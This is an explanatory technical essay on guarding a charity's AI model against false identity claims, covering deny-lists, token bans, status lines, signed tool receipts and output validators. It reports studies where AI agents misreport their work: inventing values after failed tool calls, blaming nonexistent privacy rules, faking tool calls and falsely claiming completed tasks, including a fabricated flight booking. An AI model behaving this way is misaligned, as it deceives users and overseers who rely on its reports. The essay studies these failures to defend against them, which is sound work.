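TransUnion, one of the three big American credit reporting agencies, shows what can happen when a company softens a label but barely changes the evidence behind it. In 2002 it began selling an alert to help businesses avoid customers on the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. Doing business with anyone on the list is generally unlawful. TransUnion's software compared only first and last names.

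Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (June 2021) recounts an earlier lawsuit against TransUnion. The company had flagged Sandra Jean Cortez, born in May 1944, as a match for Sandra Cortes Quintero, born in June 1971. Cortez sued in 2005 and won. The jury added a handwritten note to its verdict form urging TransUnion to revamp its business practices, and an appeals court called the company's failure to compare the available birth dates "reprehensible".

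After that verdict, TransUnion began requiring names to match exactly and calling the result a "potential match" instead of a "match". But it still did not compare birth dates, middle initials or any other new detail.

Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car from a Nissan dealership in California on 27 February 2011. The dealership ran a credit check, and his report contained the alert "INPUT NAME MATCHES NAME ON THE OFAC DATABASE". A salesman told him that Nissan would not sell him the car because he was on a "terrorist list", and his wife had to buy it in her name. When Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file, it sent a copy without the alert. In a separate letter, TransUnion told him that his name was a potential match but did not explain how to dispute it. He later cancelled a trip to Mexico.

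Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. The jury found that TransUnion had wilfully broken the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy". It awarded the class more than $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to about $40 million.

Standing, the right to bring a claim in federal court, requires a concrete harm. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that 1,853 class members had standing to seek damages over TransUnion's procedures, because the company had sent their reports to potential creditors during the seven months at issue. The other 6,332 did not, since the parties agreed that TransUnion had not sent theirs in that period. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, compared their files to a defamatory letter left in a desk drawer. Only Ramirez had standing for two further claims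 about the company's mailings.

The dissenters would have let the whole class sue, because TransUnion had violated each member's legal right. The majority assumed the violation, so it limited who may claim damages without approving of matching on names alone. The same inadequate comparison had produced all 8,185 alerts, and the two groups differed in whether a business had received the report.

TransUnion argued that "potential match" was at worst misleading, not literally false. The majority replied that being labelled a "potential terrorist" does much the same kind of harm as being labelled a "terrorist". The alert on Ramirez's own report was literally true, since his name matched one on the list. But a dealer who risks breaking the law by selling to a listed person has good reason to refuse the sale on a mere possibility, so the hedged alert led to the same refusal for Ramirez as a definite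 one would have.

The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) addressed the evidence rule itself in *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021), an opinion that classed matching on names alone as an inadequate procedure. In May 2025, the bureau withdrew the opinion and 66 other guidance documents through *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The withdrawal reflected a new policy against issuing guidance and did not dispute the opinion's reasoning.

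The charity's `some_details_shared` is also a hedged label, and it could do similar damage if the evidence rule required only a matching surname and initial. After a large flood, the sister might then receive a dozen "possible" matches for her brother, including men of 70. Comparing every available detail removes most of them, and if the charity tells her that the date of birth is missing, she need only phone the ward and ask for it. A program that closes missing-person cases has no similar way to check, so the charity should not let it act on a partial match.

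## Forbidden phrases and other rules in the prompt

Even when code chooses the verdict, the charity has to keep claims of a match out of the model's own message. A deny-list is the easiest safeguard to try because it takes minutes to write and needs no information about the patient.

### Where a deny-list can act

A developer can write the list of forbidden phrases into the prompt, for example as 'Never use the phrase "confirmed match".' The model may not comply. But an instruction can cover meaning as well as wording. The charity could add "Never tell a relative that we have identified someone", a rule that no list of phrases can fully express.

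Software can also enforce the list during generation. Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The software converts the model's score $z$ for each possible next token into a probability:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the developer sets a banned token's score to minus infinity, its probability becomes zero and the model cannot write it. Phrases are harder to ban than single words. "Confirmed" and "match" are harmless alone, so the software has to ban "match" only when it directly follows "confirmed". By then the model has already written "This is a confirmed", and it may finish the sentence with "identification".

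The last opportunity to catch a banned phrase is after the reply is complete, when ordinary code searches the text for each phrase and blocks the reply if it finds one. This search is a very simple validator that takes almost no compute and catches every exact occurrence, including those the model wrote despite its instructions.

### What a list of phrases misses

The charity's first deny-list might have two entries:

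```
confirmed match
positively identified
```

A pattern search with this list would treat some possible replies as follows:

| Reply | Result of the search | Is the reply acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| "R-2207 is a confirmed match." | Blocks | No |
| "We have found your brother. He is at St Anne's Hospital." | Passes | No |
| "You can stop looking now." | Passes | No |
| "This is not a confirmed match." | Blocks | Yes |
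| "The hospital has not positively identified this patient." | Blocks | Yes |

The search gets four of the five wrong. It passes the reply that started the trouble and blocks two sentences that would have warned the sister.

Adding "we have found" to the list would block the original reply. It would also block "We have found a record that shares some details with your brother" but miss "We've located Daniel". The charity could keep adding phrases, but the list would catch only the wordings that somebody had thought of.

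An exception for negation can let through claims that the rule should block. If the code ignores a banned phrase whenever "not" occurs earlier in the sentence, it will correctly pass "This is not a confirmed match" but also pass "Do not worry, this is a confirmed match."

Some systems compare meanings instead of exact words by converting each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measuring how close two lists are. This could catch paraphrases such as "We've located Daniel". But *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that the usual similarity measure mainly reflects topic and leaves out negation. "This is a confirmed match" and "This is not a confirmed match" have the same topic, so a filter that blocks one is likely to block the other.

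### How a model's first choice competes with a ban

An instruction in the prompt has to overcome what the model would otherwise have written. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how well a ban does this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The test used 2,500 prompts, such as "The capital of France is ___", that each had one natural one-word answer, with equal numbers covering idioms, facts, common sense, creative writing and surreal text. Rana ran each prompt with and without a sentence forbidding the expected word, and collected 16 answers per prompt under the ban, or 40,000 in all.

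Rana calls the model's probability of giving the expected word without a ban "semantic pressure", or $P_0$. The chance of a violation rose with it roughly as follows:

$$p(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(-2.95 + 2.76 P_0)}}$$

This gives a 5% chance of violation for a word the model would almost never have chosen and 45% for one it was certain to choose. The observed rates were 5% where $P_0$ was below 0.2 and 44% where it was at least 0.8. Individual prompts varied widely around the curve, so a developer could use it to estimate the average failure rate for a type of question but not to predict whether a particular reply would violate the rule.

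Rana then looked for where obedient and disobedient answers diverge inside the model, which has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. The forbidden word had almost no probability before layer 22, and the difference emerged in layers 22 to 27. For the prompts with the highest pressure, the word's final probability without the ban was about 0.93, both for prompts where the model obeyed the ban once it was added and for those where it didn't. With the ban, the final probability was 0.22 where the model obeyed and 0.86 where it didn't.

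Each layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network processes the result at each position. In the last layers, attention pushed against the forbidden word while the feed-forward networks pushed towards it. When the model used the word anyway, the push towards it was stronger and the push against it weaker.

To test whether these layers carry the ban's effect, Rana replaced the model's internal state at one layer with its state from the run without a ban. Doing this in layers 0 to 17 changed nothing. In the final layer, the replacement raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38 on average for prompts where the model had obeyed, which undid part of the suppression.

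Rana reran every experiment for the revised version of the paper after finding errors in the first, including one in the measure of pressure.

#### Does naming a word make it more likely?

*Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) reports that language models became more likely to produce a word after an instruction not to mention it, much as people who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. The effect was strongest when related but distracting text followed the instruction.

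Rana's results suggest that this explains only a minority of failures. The ban raised the forbidden word's probability in 27% of the prompts where the model disobeyed and 13% of those where it obeyed. In another 40% of failures, the ban clearly lowered the probability but not enough, and in the rest it had little effect.

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) also reports more moderate results. A concept remained detectable in a model's internal activity after an instruction to suppress it, but it was usually less detectable than when the text only mentioned it. Naming a forbidden word is therefore a risk, but most bans will not backfire.

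A small edit to an instruction can affect compliance as much as the choice between "do" and "don't". *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) compared different phrasings of instructions that set an exact count. One version with "avoid" reduced compliance by 20.5 percentage points compared with a positive version, while another version with "avoid" made little difference. Moving the target later in a positive instruction reduced compliance by 18.2 points. The charity would therefore have to test the exact sentence it plans to use.

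### Three ways of forbidding words in a game of Taboo

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word without using certain related words, and the others try to guess it. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two open models play in Italian with 194 cards. The models were Gemma 3 4B and gpt-oss-20b, which the researchers ran with and without written reasoning before the answer.

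They compared three ways to enforce the rules, from mildest to deepest. The first was an instruction in the prompt. The second blocked words during generation, either by banning tokens in advance or by checking each completed word and going back to replace it if it was forbidden. The third changed the model's internal activity to steer it away from the forbidden concepts. The table gives the share of descriptions that followed the rules, including the rule against giving away the answer.

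| Method | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | gpt-oss-20b with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Tokens banned in advance | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Completed words checked | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| Internal steering | 55.7% | not tested | not tested |

Blocking almost eliminated the forbidden words, but the models sometimes replaced them with the answer itself, a worse choice that neither the prompt nor the software prohibited. For gpt-oss-20b without reasoning, either kind of blocking raised the share of descriptions that gave away the answer from 12.9% with no rule to 17.5%.

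Banning tokens in advance also blocked many harmless words. One card listed the Italian phrase "per la miseria" as forbidden, which contains the everyday words "per" ("for") and "la" ("the"). The software therefore banned 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and unrelated words that began with the same letters. Checking completed words avoided most of these unintended bans.

The methods also affected how well the descriptions conveyed the intended word. Eight people read 20 descriptions each and guessed the word correctly 38.1% of the time after blocking, 31.0% after steering and 23.4% after an instruction in the prompt. With so few readers, chance could explain much of the difference. Candussio and colleagues suggest that blocking forces a model to paraphrase more precisely, while an instruction makes it overcautious and vague.

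Some blocked descriptions were fluent but wrong. For "semolina", Gemma described a small, often salty drop of liquid, like a tear. Steering caused many descriptions to drift out of Italian, including 44.8% of those that people read.

### From forbidden words to forbidden claims

A Taboo player succeeds by conveying an idea without the words most closely associated with it, which is what the charity wants to prevent. If software blocks "confirmed match" and the model writes "Your brother is safe in hospital", the model has obeyed the list but still misled the sister. The 98.5% compliance rate is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would withhold a forbidden claim.

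Rana's experiment may exaggerate the difficulty of obeying a ban, because the model had to answer in a single word and the ban ruled out the only good one. The charity's assistant can use a truthful alternative, such as "A record shares some details with your brother." The models in both studies are also small, and a larger one might obey more reliably. Reasoning alone raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance with an instruction from 72.2% to 97.4%.

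The link between pressure and violation probably carries over in some form. The sister's question makes good news a natural continuation, so an instruction not to announce a match opposes what the model would otherwise be likely to write. But the probability of a single word cannot measure this pressure, because the same claim can begin with "We", "Good", "Daniel" or almost any other word.

To test for the claim directly, the charity's staff could write 50 enquiries that the register cannot settle and give the assistant's replies to colleagues who haven't seen the records. If those colleagues believe that the charity has found somebody, the instruction has failed, whatever words the assistant used.

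### What happens as rules accumulate

Developers may be tempted to add another rule to the prompt after each mistake. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested how many rules five models could follow at once while writing a short essay. Every prompt included the same five rules, such as a word limit and a fixed closing sentence. The other rules required or forbade particular words. A program checked every rule, and an essay counted as perfect only if it broke none of them.

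| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

A longer list of rules gives a model more chances to break one, so perfect scores would become rarer even if it followed each rule as reliably as before. But if Claude Sonnet 5 had kept to its 93.8% success rate from the ten-rule test, it would still have written a perfect essay about 60% of the time with 80 rules (0.938 to the power of 8). It never wrote one, which suggests that the added rules made each rule harder to follow.

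Fitting dozens of required words into a short essay is harder than leaving out dozens of banned phrases, so a long deny-list might do less damage than these figures suggest. Eliav's study has not been peer reviewed and covers only rules that a program can check. It recommends redesigning a prompt when it reaches around 40 rules, for example by moving some of them into a separate validation step, but it did not test whether this restores compliance.

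Eliav presented the rules as plain text, prose, a table and a formatted list, and no format was reliably best. Moving the rules between the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and the user's message helped some models and hurt others.

The results also don't show that a long list of rules causes models to invent facts. In a separate experiment that did not vary the number of rules, Eliav asked models about details missing from a long fictional text, and they invented an answer in none of 5,760 cases. As the text approached each model's length limit, the models increasingly refused to answer questions that contained a false assumption. For the charity, a more immediate danger is that a model fails to follow an important ban listed among many minor ones about tone and layout.

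### Naming a failure state

A ban specifies what the model should leave out but not what to write instead. This matters most when a search finds nothing usable, because the sister still expects an answer. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) studied how models respond in this situation.

The test set had 1,024 questions across 16 fictional fields, including banking, medical results and flights. Each question asked for an exact value that the model could obtain only through a tool call, such as the balance of a particular account. The software forced the model to make the call and then returned one of eight kinds of unusable result. The model could try again but always received the same result.

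A second model sorted the replies into four groups. An honest report gave no value and cited the failed search as the reason. A fabrication gave a value without a warning, either by inventing one or by repeating corrupted content as the answer. An unfaithful refusal gave no value and cited a false reason, such as a nonexistent policy. A hedged reply gave a value with a warning, which happened once in 5,111 replies. The researchers counted fabrications and unfaithful refusals as dishonest.

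The main analysis covers 688 of the questions. In the other 336, the tool did not offer the requested information, so the model could truthfully refuse on those grounds. The main model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave dishonest replies 14.10% of the time when a prompt like those used in real applications told it to base its answer on the value returned by the tool. Without that instruction, the rate was 10.17%.

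#### Signalled and unsignalled failures

The rate depended mostly on whether the software reported the failed call to the model as a failure. A tool result usually includes a status, and in six of the eight failures the status was "ok" even though the result was useless.

| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| Unreadable characters in place of the value | ok | 23.3% |
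| An outdated or unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| A response without the necessary field | ok | 14.0% |
| An empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error | error | 0.0% |
| A time-out | error | 0.0% |

These figures are for the deployment-style prompt. Under the other prompts tested on the same questions, the rate for signalled failures never exceeded 1.2%. The model reported a failure honestly when the result was marked as an error, but it often didn't recognise a failure that wasn't marked.

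This suggests that the charity could fix the problem outside the model, in the code that searches the register. That code can check whether the result has the expected fields and readable values, and change the status to "error" if it does not. Sethi and colleagues propose this kind of conversion but did not test it. It would also help with the broken search that returns an empty list, if the code can tell it from a completed search with no results.

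#### The line that reduced dishonest replies

Sethi and colleagues then compared three changes to the deployment prompt. Adding an instruction to verify the tool's result reduced dishonest replies from 14.10% to 6.54%. Replacing the instruction to rely on the tool with one to verify its result reduced them to 4.51%. Neither change gave the model an approved way to report a failure.

The third change required the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before its answer and to choose FAILED whenever the tool returned no usable value. Dishonest replies fell from 97 of the 688 to 6 (0.87%). Compared with the original prompt, 92 replies improved and one got worse.

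The researchers attribute the advantage to the named failure state. But the instruction also listed most of the test's kinds of bad result, including null values and redacted placeholders, so part of the gain may come from that list. The instruction could work less well on failures it doesn't list.

Adding the same instruction to the standard prompts of three frameworks for building language model applications also reduced dishonest replies, from 28.29% to 6.09% with CrewAI, from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex and from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents. These rates are still several times higher than the best result of 0.87%, so a developer should not expect to match it in every application. None of the nine frameworks the researchers audited included instructions for the model on what to do after a tool failure.

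Code can easily check the status line. More than 99.6% of the replies marked FAILED were honest reports, while between 45.8% and 49.1% of replies without a status line contained fabrications. The charity could therefore withhold any reply that lacks the line. It would still have to check the text below a FAILED line, because the researchers saw some replies that correctly reported a failure and then gave a false reason for it.

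#### Limits of the evidence

The full comparison used one model. The team ran part of the study on three others and saw the same general pattern, but did not test the status line on them. The tools were stubs, simple programs that returned prepared results, so the 14.10% does not estimate how often an application will mislead its users, which would also depend on how often real tools fail.

The model that graded the replies came from the same family as the model that wrote them. One person checked 30 of the grader's labels. On questions within the tool's scope, the person and the grader agreed 94.4% of the time, and the grader had caught all ten fabrications in the sample. This check supports the large difference between prompts more strongly than the exact value of 0.87%.

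The most important gap for the charity is that every test call failed, so the study cannot show how often a model writes FAILED after a search that worked. Suppose the charity runs 1,000 searches and 50 return unusable results. At the study's rates, the status line would reduce dishonest replies from about seven to fewer than one. But if the model also marked 2% of the 950 good results as FAILED, it would wrongly tell 19 families that a search had failed. The charity would need to test the instruction on successful searches before using it.

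### When safety language supplies a false excuse

Few of the dishonest replies in the deployment test were unfaithful refusals. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) found that an ordinary safety rule can make such refusals more common. The study gave four models routine requests and returned empty, incomplete or malformed results marked as successful. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models, all much older than today's leading systems.

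With a neutral prompt, only one of 396 usable replies (0.25%) blamed a rule or restriction that did not exist. When Singh added instructions to prioritise privacy and data security and not to share restricted information, the count rose to 15 of 380 (3.95%). Nine of the 15 involved medical records. For instance, when a search for a patient's allergies returned nothing usable, a model blamed "privacy and security protocols", although no rule prevented the search.

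Fifteen cases are too few to estimate a precise rate, but the increase is unlikely to be due to chance, and it appeared in all four models. The charity has good reason to mention privacy in its prompt. If its search fails and the assistant tells the sister that hospital records are confidential, she may conclude that Daniel is in the hospital and that staff are hiding it from her. The charity's engineers would see what looks like a proper refusal and might not repair the search.

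Singh also reports that 56.6% of replies under the neutral prompt were fabrications, a far higher share than Sethi and colleagues found. Much of the difference may come from Singh's definition of fabrication, which includes the reply "there is no profile data available", although that reply would be correct if a working search had found nobody.

Singh proposes detecting false excuses by searching replies for words such as "privacy" and "restricted" whenever the tool's result is unusable. This condition makes the deny-list more precise, because it does not flag genuine privacy refusals when the search has worked. With the neutral prompt, the check raised no false alarms but missed the one false excuse, which was that the task exceeded the limits of the model's functions.

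### When to forbid and when to offer an alternative

If the model must write about a subject, the prompt should give it a statement it is allowed to make. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) offers some indirect support for this. When negation ruled out a model's original answer, the model changed it in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases, and it often did better when it already favoured another answer. For the charity's message, "Explain how to reach the ward and what to ask" is more useful than "Do not congratulate the relative", because it tells the model what to write.

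The permitted statements have to cover every outcome. A choice between OK and FAILED would not have prevented "We have found your brother", because the search for Daniel worked. It returned a real record that did not show who the patient was, so the model could truthfully write OK and then announce a match. The charity needs a separate state for an unresolved identity, which its specification provides as `some_details_shared`.

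A ban suits statements the assistant never has a good reason to make, such as telling a relative that somebody has died. The prompt can forbid the claim in one sentence, while the code searches finished replies for "died", "passed away" and similar phrases. Keeping the full list in the code avoids naming every forbidden phrase to the model and adding dozens of rules to the prompt.

Even this list will catch some acceptable replies. For example, the sister may ask what would happen if Daniel had died, and the assistant may need to explain that the police or the hospital would contact the family. A caseworker should see that reply before the software discards it. The charity should also search for each proposed phrase in past replies that staff have judged correct, and should not block the phrase automatically if it appears in many of them.

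## Checking a reply against records and tool results

A deny-list blocks the words "We have found your brother" whether or not they are true. Code can test some claims directly by comparing the reply with the register and with the log of what the software did. Once a claim is in the form of fields, such as a name, a date or a count, the comparison needs no judgement of language. The charity's code can ask five questions:

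- Does the record behind the reply exist?
- Do the record's fields equal the values in the reply?
- Did the tool call that the reply mentions or implies run?
- Did the call return what the reply attributes to it?
- If the reply reports finding nothing, did a search finish and return an empty result?

### Running the checks on the reply about Daniel

The assistant wrote, "We have found your brother. He is at St Anne's Hospital." It didn't mention a search or a record number, so the validator takes both from the tool receipt for the sister's enquiry. The search finished at 9:00 on 4 June 2026 and returned one entry, R-2207.

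| Claim, stated or implied | What the code compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant searched the register | The tool receipt for this enquiry | Passes |
| The search found a record | The number of results, and R-2207 in the register | Passes |
| The record names St Anne's Hospital | The hospital field | Passes |
| The patient is Daniel Osei, born 14 March 1985 | Surname, initial, sex and age agree, but the date of birth is missing | Undecided |
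| He is there now | The entry gives only an admission date | Undecided |

The identity claim stays undecided because the date of birth, the most informative field, is missing. Two values can match or differ, but they can't be compared if one is missing. If the code treats a missing date of birth as a match, it will identify any D. Osei of about the right age as Daniel. If it treats the missing date as a conflict, the sister may lose her only lead.

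Database software can make the second mistake by default. In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, comparing a date with an empty field gives "unknown", and a search returns only rows where the condition is true. A search for people named Osei born on 14 March 1985 would therefore leave out R-2207, and the assistant would report that the register has no matching record. The charity should search by name and compare dates of birth afterwards.

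Since two claims are undecided, the validator blocks the reply, and the application shows the permitted sentence for `some_details_shared`.

### Exact comparison in medical device reports

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a similar validator used by a German expert who assesses damaged medical devices for insurers and courts. A language model drafts each chapter of the expert's report, and other software compares the draft with the case data. It looks for exact matches on dates, numbers and identifiers, and uses similarity scores for free text.

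In one example, the case data contain the identifier BF-1HTJ0 and the date 2024-11-03, while the draft has BF-1HTJO and 03.11.2024. The software accepts the date as the same day in another format. It flags the draft's identifier for ending in the letter O instead of a zero, a difference a tired reader could easily miss.

Accepting different formats takes care. The charity would want "St Anne's" to match "Saint Anne's", but 03/06/2026 means 3 June in Britain and 6 March in the United States. The code has to interpret each register's dates using that register's convention.

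The comparison looks for details in the draft that the source lacks and details in the source that the draft omits. In Daniel's case, "He is at St Anne's Hospital" omits the admission date, so an entry from 3 June reads as current.

The software also checks the case data before it calls the model. For a description of the damage, it requires the device's category, plus either the device's type and serial number or a damage description and the party involved. If these requirements aren't met, the model writes nothing. The charity could likewise not call the model when a search fails, so that the model can't invent a result.

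Sigloch and Benzmüller tested each component 100 times, using invented details that they had inserted and real details that they had removed:

| Component | Invented content caught | Missing content caught |
|---|---|---|
| Check before drafting | not applicable | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | 83% | 90% |
| Phrases | 76% | 90% |
| Whole statements | 72% | 65% |

An exact comparison always detects a difference between the two values it is given. The software's patterns therefore probably failed to extract the 17% of invented values that went undetected. Sigloch and Benzmüller acknowledge that the results depend on how well those patterns cover the domain. The tests included correct statements, but the main results do not include a false alarm rate.

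The expert wrote three reports with the system and three without, and finished about 30% faster with it. His final review took twice as long, however, so some of the time saved on writing went into checking.

### How a tool receipt works

A comparison with the log is worthless if the model can write the log. If the model reports "Search completed, one result" and the validator accepts that sentence as evidence, it is checking one piece of generated text against another. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proposes receipts that the model cannot forge. The process has six steps:

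1. The model requests a tool call, such as a search of the register for "Osei".
2. The surrounding software runs the call.
3. The software writes a receipt with a unique number, the tool's name, the time, the number of results and key facts copied from the result. It adds a hash of the query and a hash of the raw result. A hash is a short code computed from data, and changing one character of the data produces a different code.
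4. The software signs the receipt by computing another code from the receipt's contents and a secret key. The model never receives the key, so it cannot produce a valid signature for a call that did not run.
5. The software gives the model the result and the receipt number. The model writes its reply and adds a list of its factual claims, labelling each with its type of source and the number of the supporting receipt.
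6. The validator looks up each receipt, checks the signature and compares the claim with the contents.

In the invented case, the receipt for the sister's search might look like this:

```
{
  "id": "T-381",
  "tool": "register_search",
  "input_hash": "9c1e...",
  "output_hash": "47ab...",
  "result_count": 1,
  "facts": {"record": "R-2207", "name": "D. Osei",
            "hospital": "St Anne's"},
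  "time": "2026-06-04T09:00",
  "signature": "e05d..."
}
```

The validator chooses a test for each claim based on its label. If the model labels a claim as direct tool output, the validator compares its counts and facts with the receipt. A claim that something is absent requires a result count of zero, and a claim from an outside source requires a record that the software fetched that source. For an inference, the validator checks only that the premises appear in the receipt. It flags anything else as unverifiable.

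This would not have stopped the false confirmation. Suppose the assistant labels "We have found your brother" as an inference from T-381. The register does list a D. Osei at St Anne's, so the premises are in the receipt and the claim passes. Basu's system does not test whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The sister would see that the claim is an inference, but she might not know how weak it is. The charity should add a rule that blocks every inference about identity.

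The signature on the sample receipt in Basu's paper covers the receipt number, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time, but not the result count or the facts. Basu writes that altering the count would invalidate the signature, which is not true of the sample. Developers should avoid this gap by signing every field. The charity should also keep the query in readable form, because its staff could not tell from a hash that somebody had searched for "Osie".

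An ordinary log gives similar protection against invented calls if the model cannot write to it. Tampering is a real risk with agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of tool calls. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) cites an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

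### How many planted errors the receipts exposed

Basu tested the system on 1,800 simulated replies in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 600 were correct and 1,200 contained errors that Basu had planted, with 200 of each type.

| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never ran | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
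| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a fact | 82.3% |
| A source that the system never opened | 78.4% |

The system wrongly flagged 4% of correct replies and added about 12 milliseconds to each reply. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six types are equally common and their detection rates average 87%, so the figures are best treated as approximate.

The planted errors are also easy for the method to catch. Basu made them by altering correct replies, for example by changing "3 emails" to "5 emails", which a receipt with a count of three contradicts. A real model might write "several emails", which no count contradicts. Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler and differently distributed.

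The system missed about 6% of the invented calls, even though no receipts existed for them. The likely weak point is the step that matches a sentence to a receipt. Depending on the model, 85% to 92% of replies included the list of labelled claims, and the system treated the rest as unsupported. It can catch a missing call or a wrong count without labels. But it relies partly on labels to detect inferences presented as facts, so a model that mislabels its inferences weakens the test most relevant to Daniel.

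### False claims that an action is complete

The charity's assistant may also act, for instance by adding Daniel to a list of missing people. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied how often agents claim to have completed a task when they have not. The main data were 9,876 simulated customer service conversations with agents from eight model families. The agent failed in 1,730 of these conversations, meaning that the final state of the database was wrong.

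In 616 of the failures (36% of failures and about 6% of all conversations), the agent told the customer that the work was done. The share was between 45% and 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani treats this difference as only suggestive, because telecom was the only set of tasks where the customer could check. Among the models, the share ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned in writing that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

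Advani used word patterns to classify the agents' closing messages, and a manual check of 200 messages confirmed 91.5% of the labels. A second dataset did not need this step because its agents, built on older models, recorded "success" or "fail" in a database. The agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had such a record.

#### Why model judges missed them

Many developers would give the conversation to a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output, and ask whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judges with several prompts and measured their AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. No judge scored above 0.65, and the best judge did no better when given the full task specification.

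The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence that the agent had completed the task. They were more suspicious of agents that reported failure than of agents that falsely claimed success. Newer judges than those Advani tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, might do better.

A classifier based on word frequencies scored about 0.83. When each method could send 10% of conversations to a human reviewer, the classifier found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of the classifier's flags were false alarms. Its score also fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or vice versa.

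Both methods look for signs of failure in the conversation. The benchmark identified failures more directly, by comparing the database with the state that each task required. The charity has no such state prepared in advance, but it can look up any record the assistant claims to have changed. If the assistant writes "I have added Daniel to the missing persons list", code can check for his entry before the sister receives the message. Advani also recommends such direct checks where the stakes are high.

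### The flight booking that nobody verified

An agent can build further actions on its own false claim. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, report tests of three agents by the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes. In one run, an agent had to book flights on a website and add them to a calendar:

1. The agent clicked "Pay". The browser tool's response included an instruction to take a snapshot of the page to see any changes, but the agent only waited.
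2. The agent wrote that it could see a message saying "Payment has been completed". No tool result contained that message, and the next snapshot still showed the payment form.
3. It clicked something else, again took no snapshot, and described a page of reservation details that no tool had returned.
4. It created two real calendar events with flight times, the reservation number HT001492 and the status "confirmed".
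5. It told the user that the booking was complete.

The reply would pass a check that the tool calls ran, because the agent did click and create the events. It fails when code searches the booking site's results for a payment confirmation or reservation number and finds neither.

The validator should accept a reservation number only if it appears in a result from the booking site. A calendar tool usually returns the event it has just created, so after step 4 the unsupported number, HT001492, might appear in a genuine tool result, and a validator that searched every result would find it there. The check should run both before the agent writes to the calendar and before the final reply.

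Other failures in the study were easier to detect. One agent wrote in a welcome email that the employee handbook was attached, but the call that sent the email had no attachment. Agents also guessed a colleague's email address, in six cases using "angsana.com" when the staff database had "angsanacapital.com". An exact comparison with the database would have caught all of these addresses.

### When a tool wrongly reports success

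Sometimes the tool's report is misleading. Many command-line programs ask for confirmation before they delete or change something. If the software that runs the agent has closed the program's input, nobody can answer. In *RECEIPT*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 156 such commands with closed input, and 18 returned a success code without doing what the command requested. For example, a command to delete files after confirmation left the files in place. A signed receipt of that call would accurately record the success code, even though the files were not deleted.

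The researchers built a tool, also called RECEIPT, that keeps a program's input open, detects when the program is waiting for an answer and reports this to the model. These reports describe a running program and are not signed records for a validator. In 225 runs with five older open models, completion claims that failed a hidden check of the final state fell from 34 to 9, and completed tasks rose from 153 to 176.

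Better information therefore prevented many false claims, but nine remained, so the charity should still check the outcome. Yang and colleagues detected those nine with a script that inspected the files and databases after each run. For the charity, finding Daniel's entry on the missing persons list is stronger evidence than a status of "success" from the list.

### "Nothing found" and claims of a complete search

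If only one of the six registers has been searched and the result count is zero, the claim "No hospital in the area has admitted your brother" would still pass Basu's absence test. The charity also needs to check that the registers named in the receipts cover all the hospitals the reply refers to.

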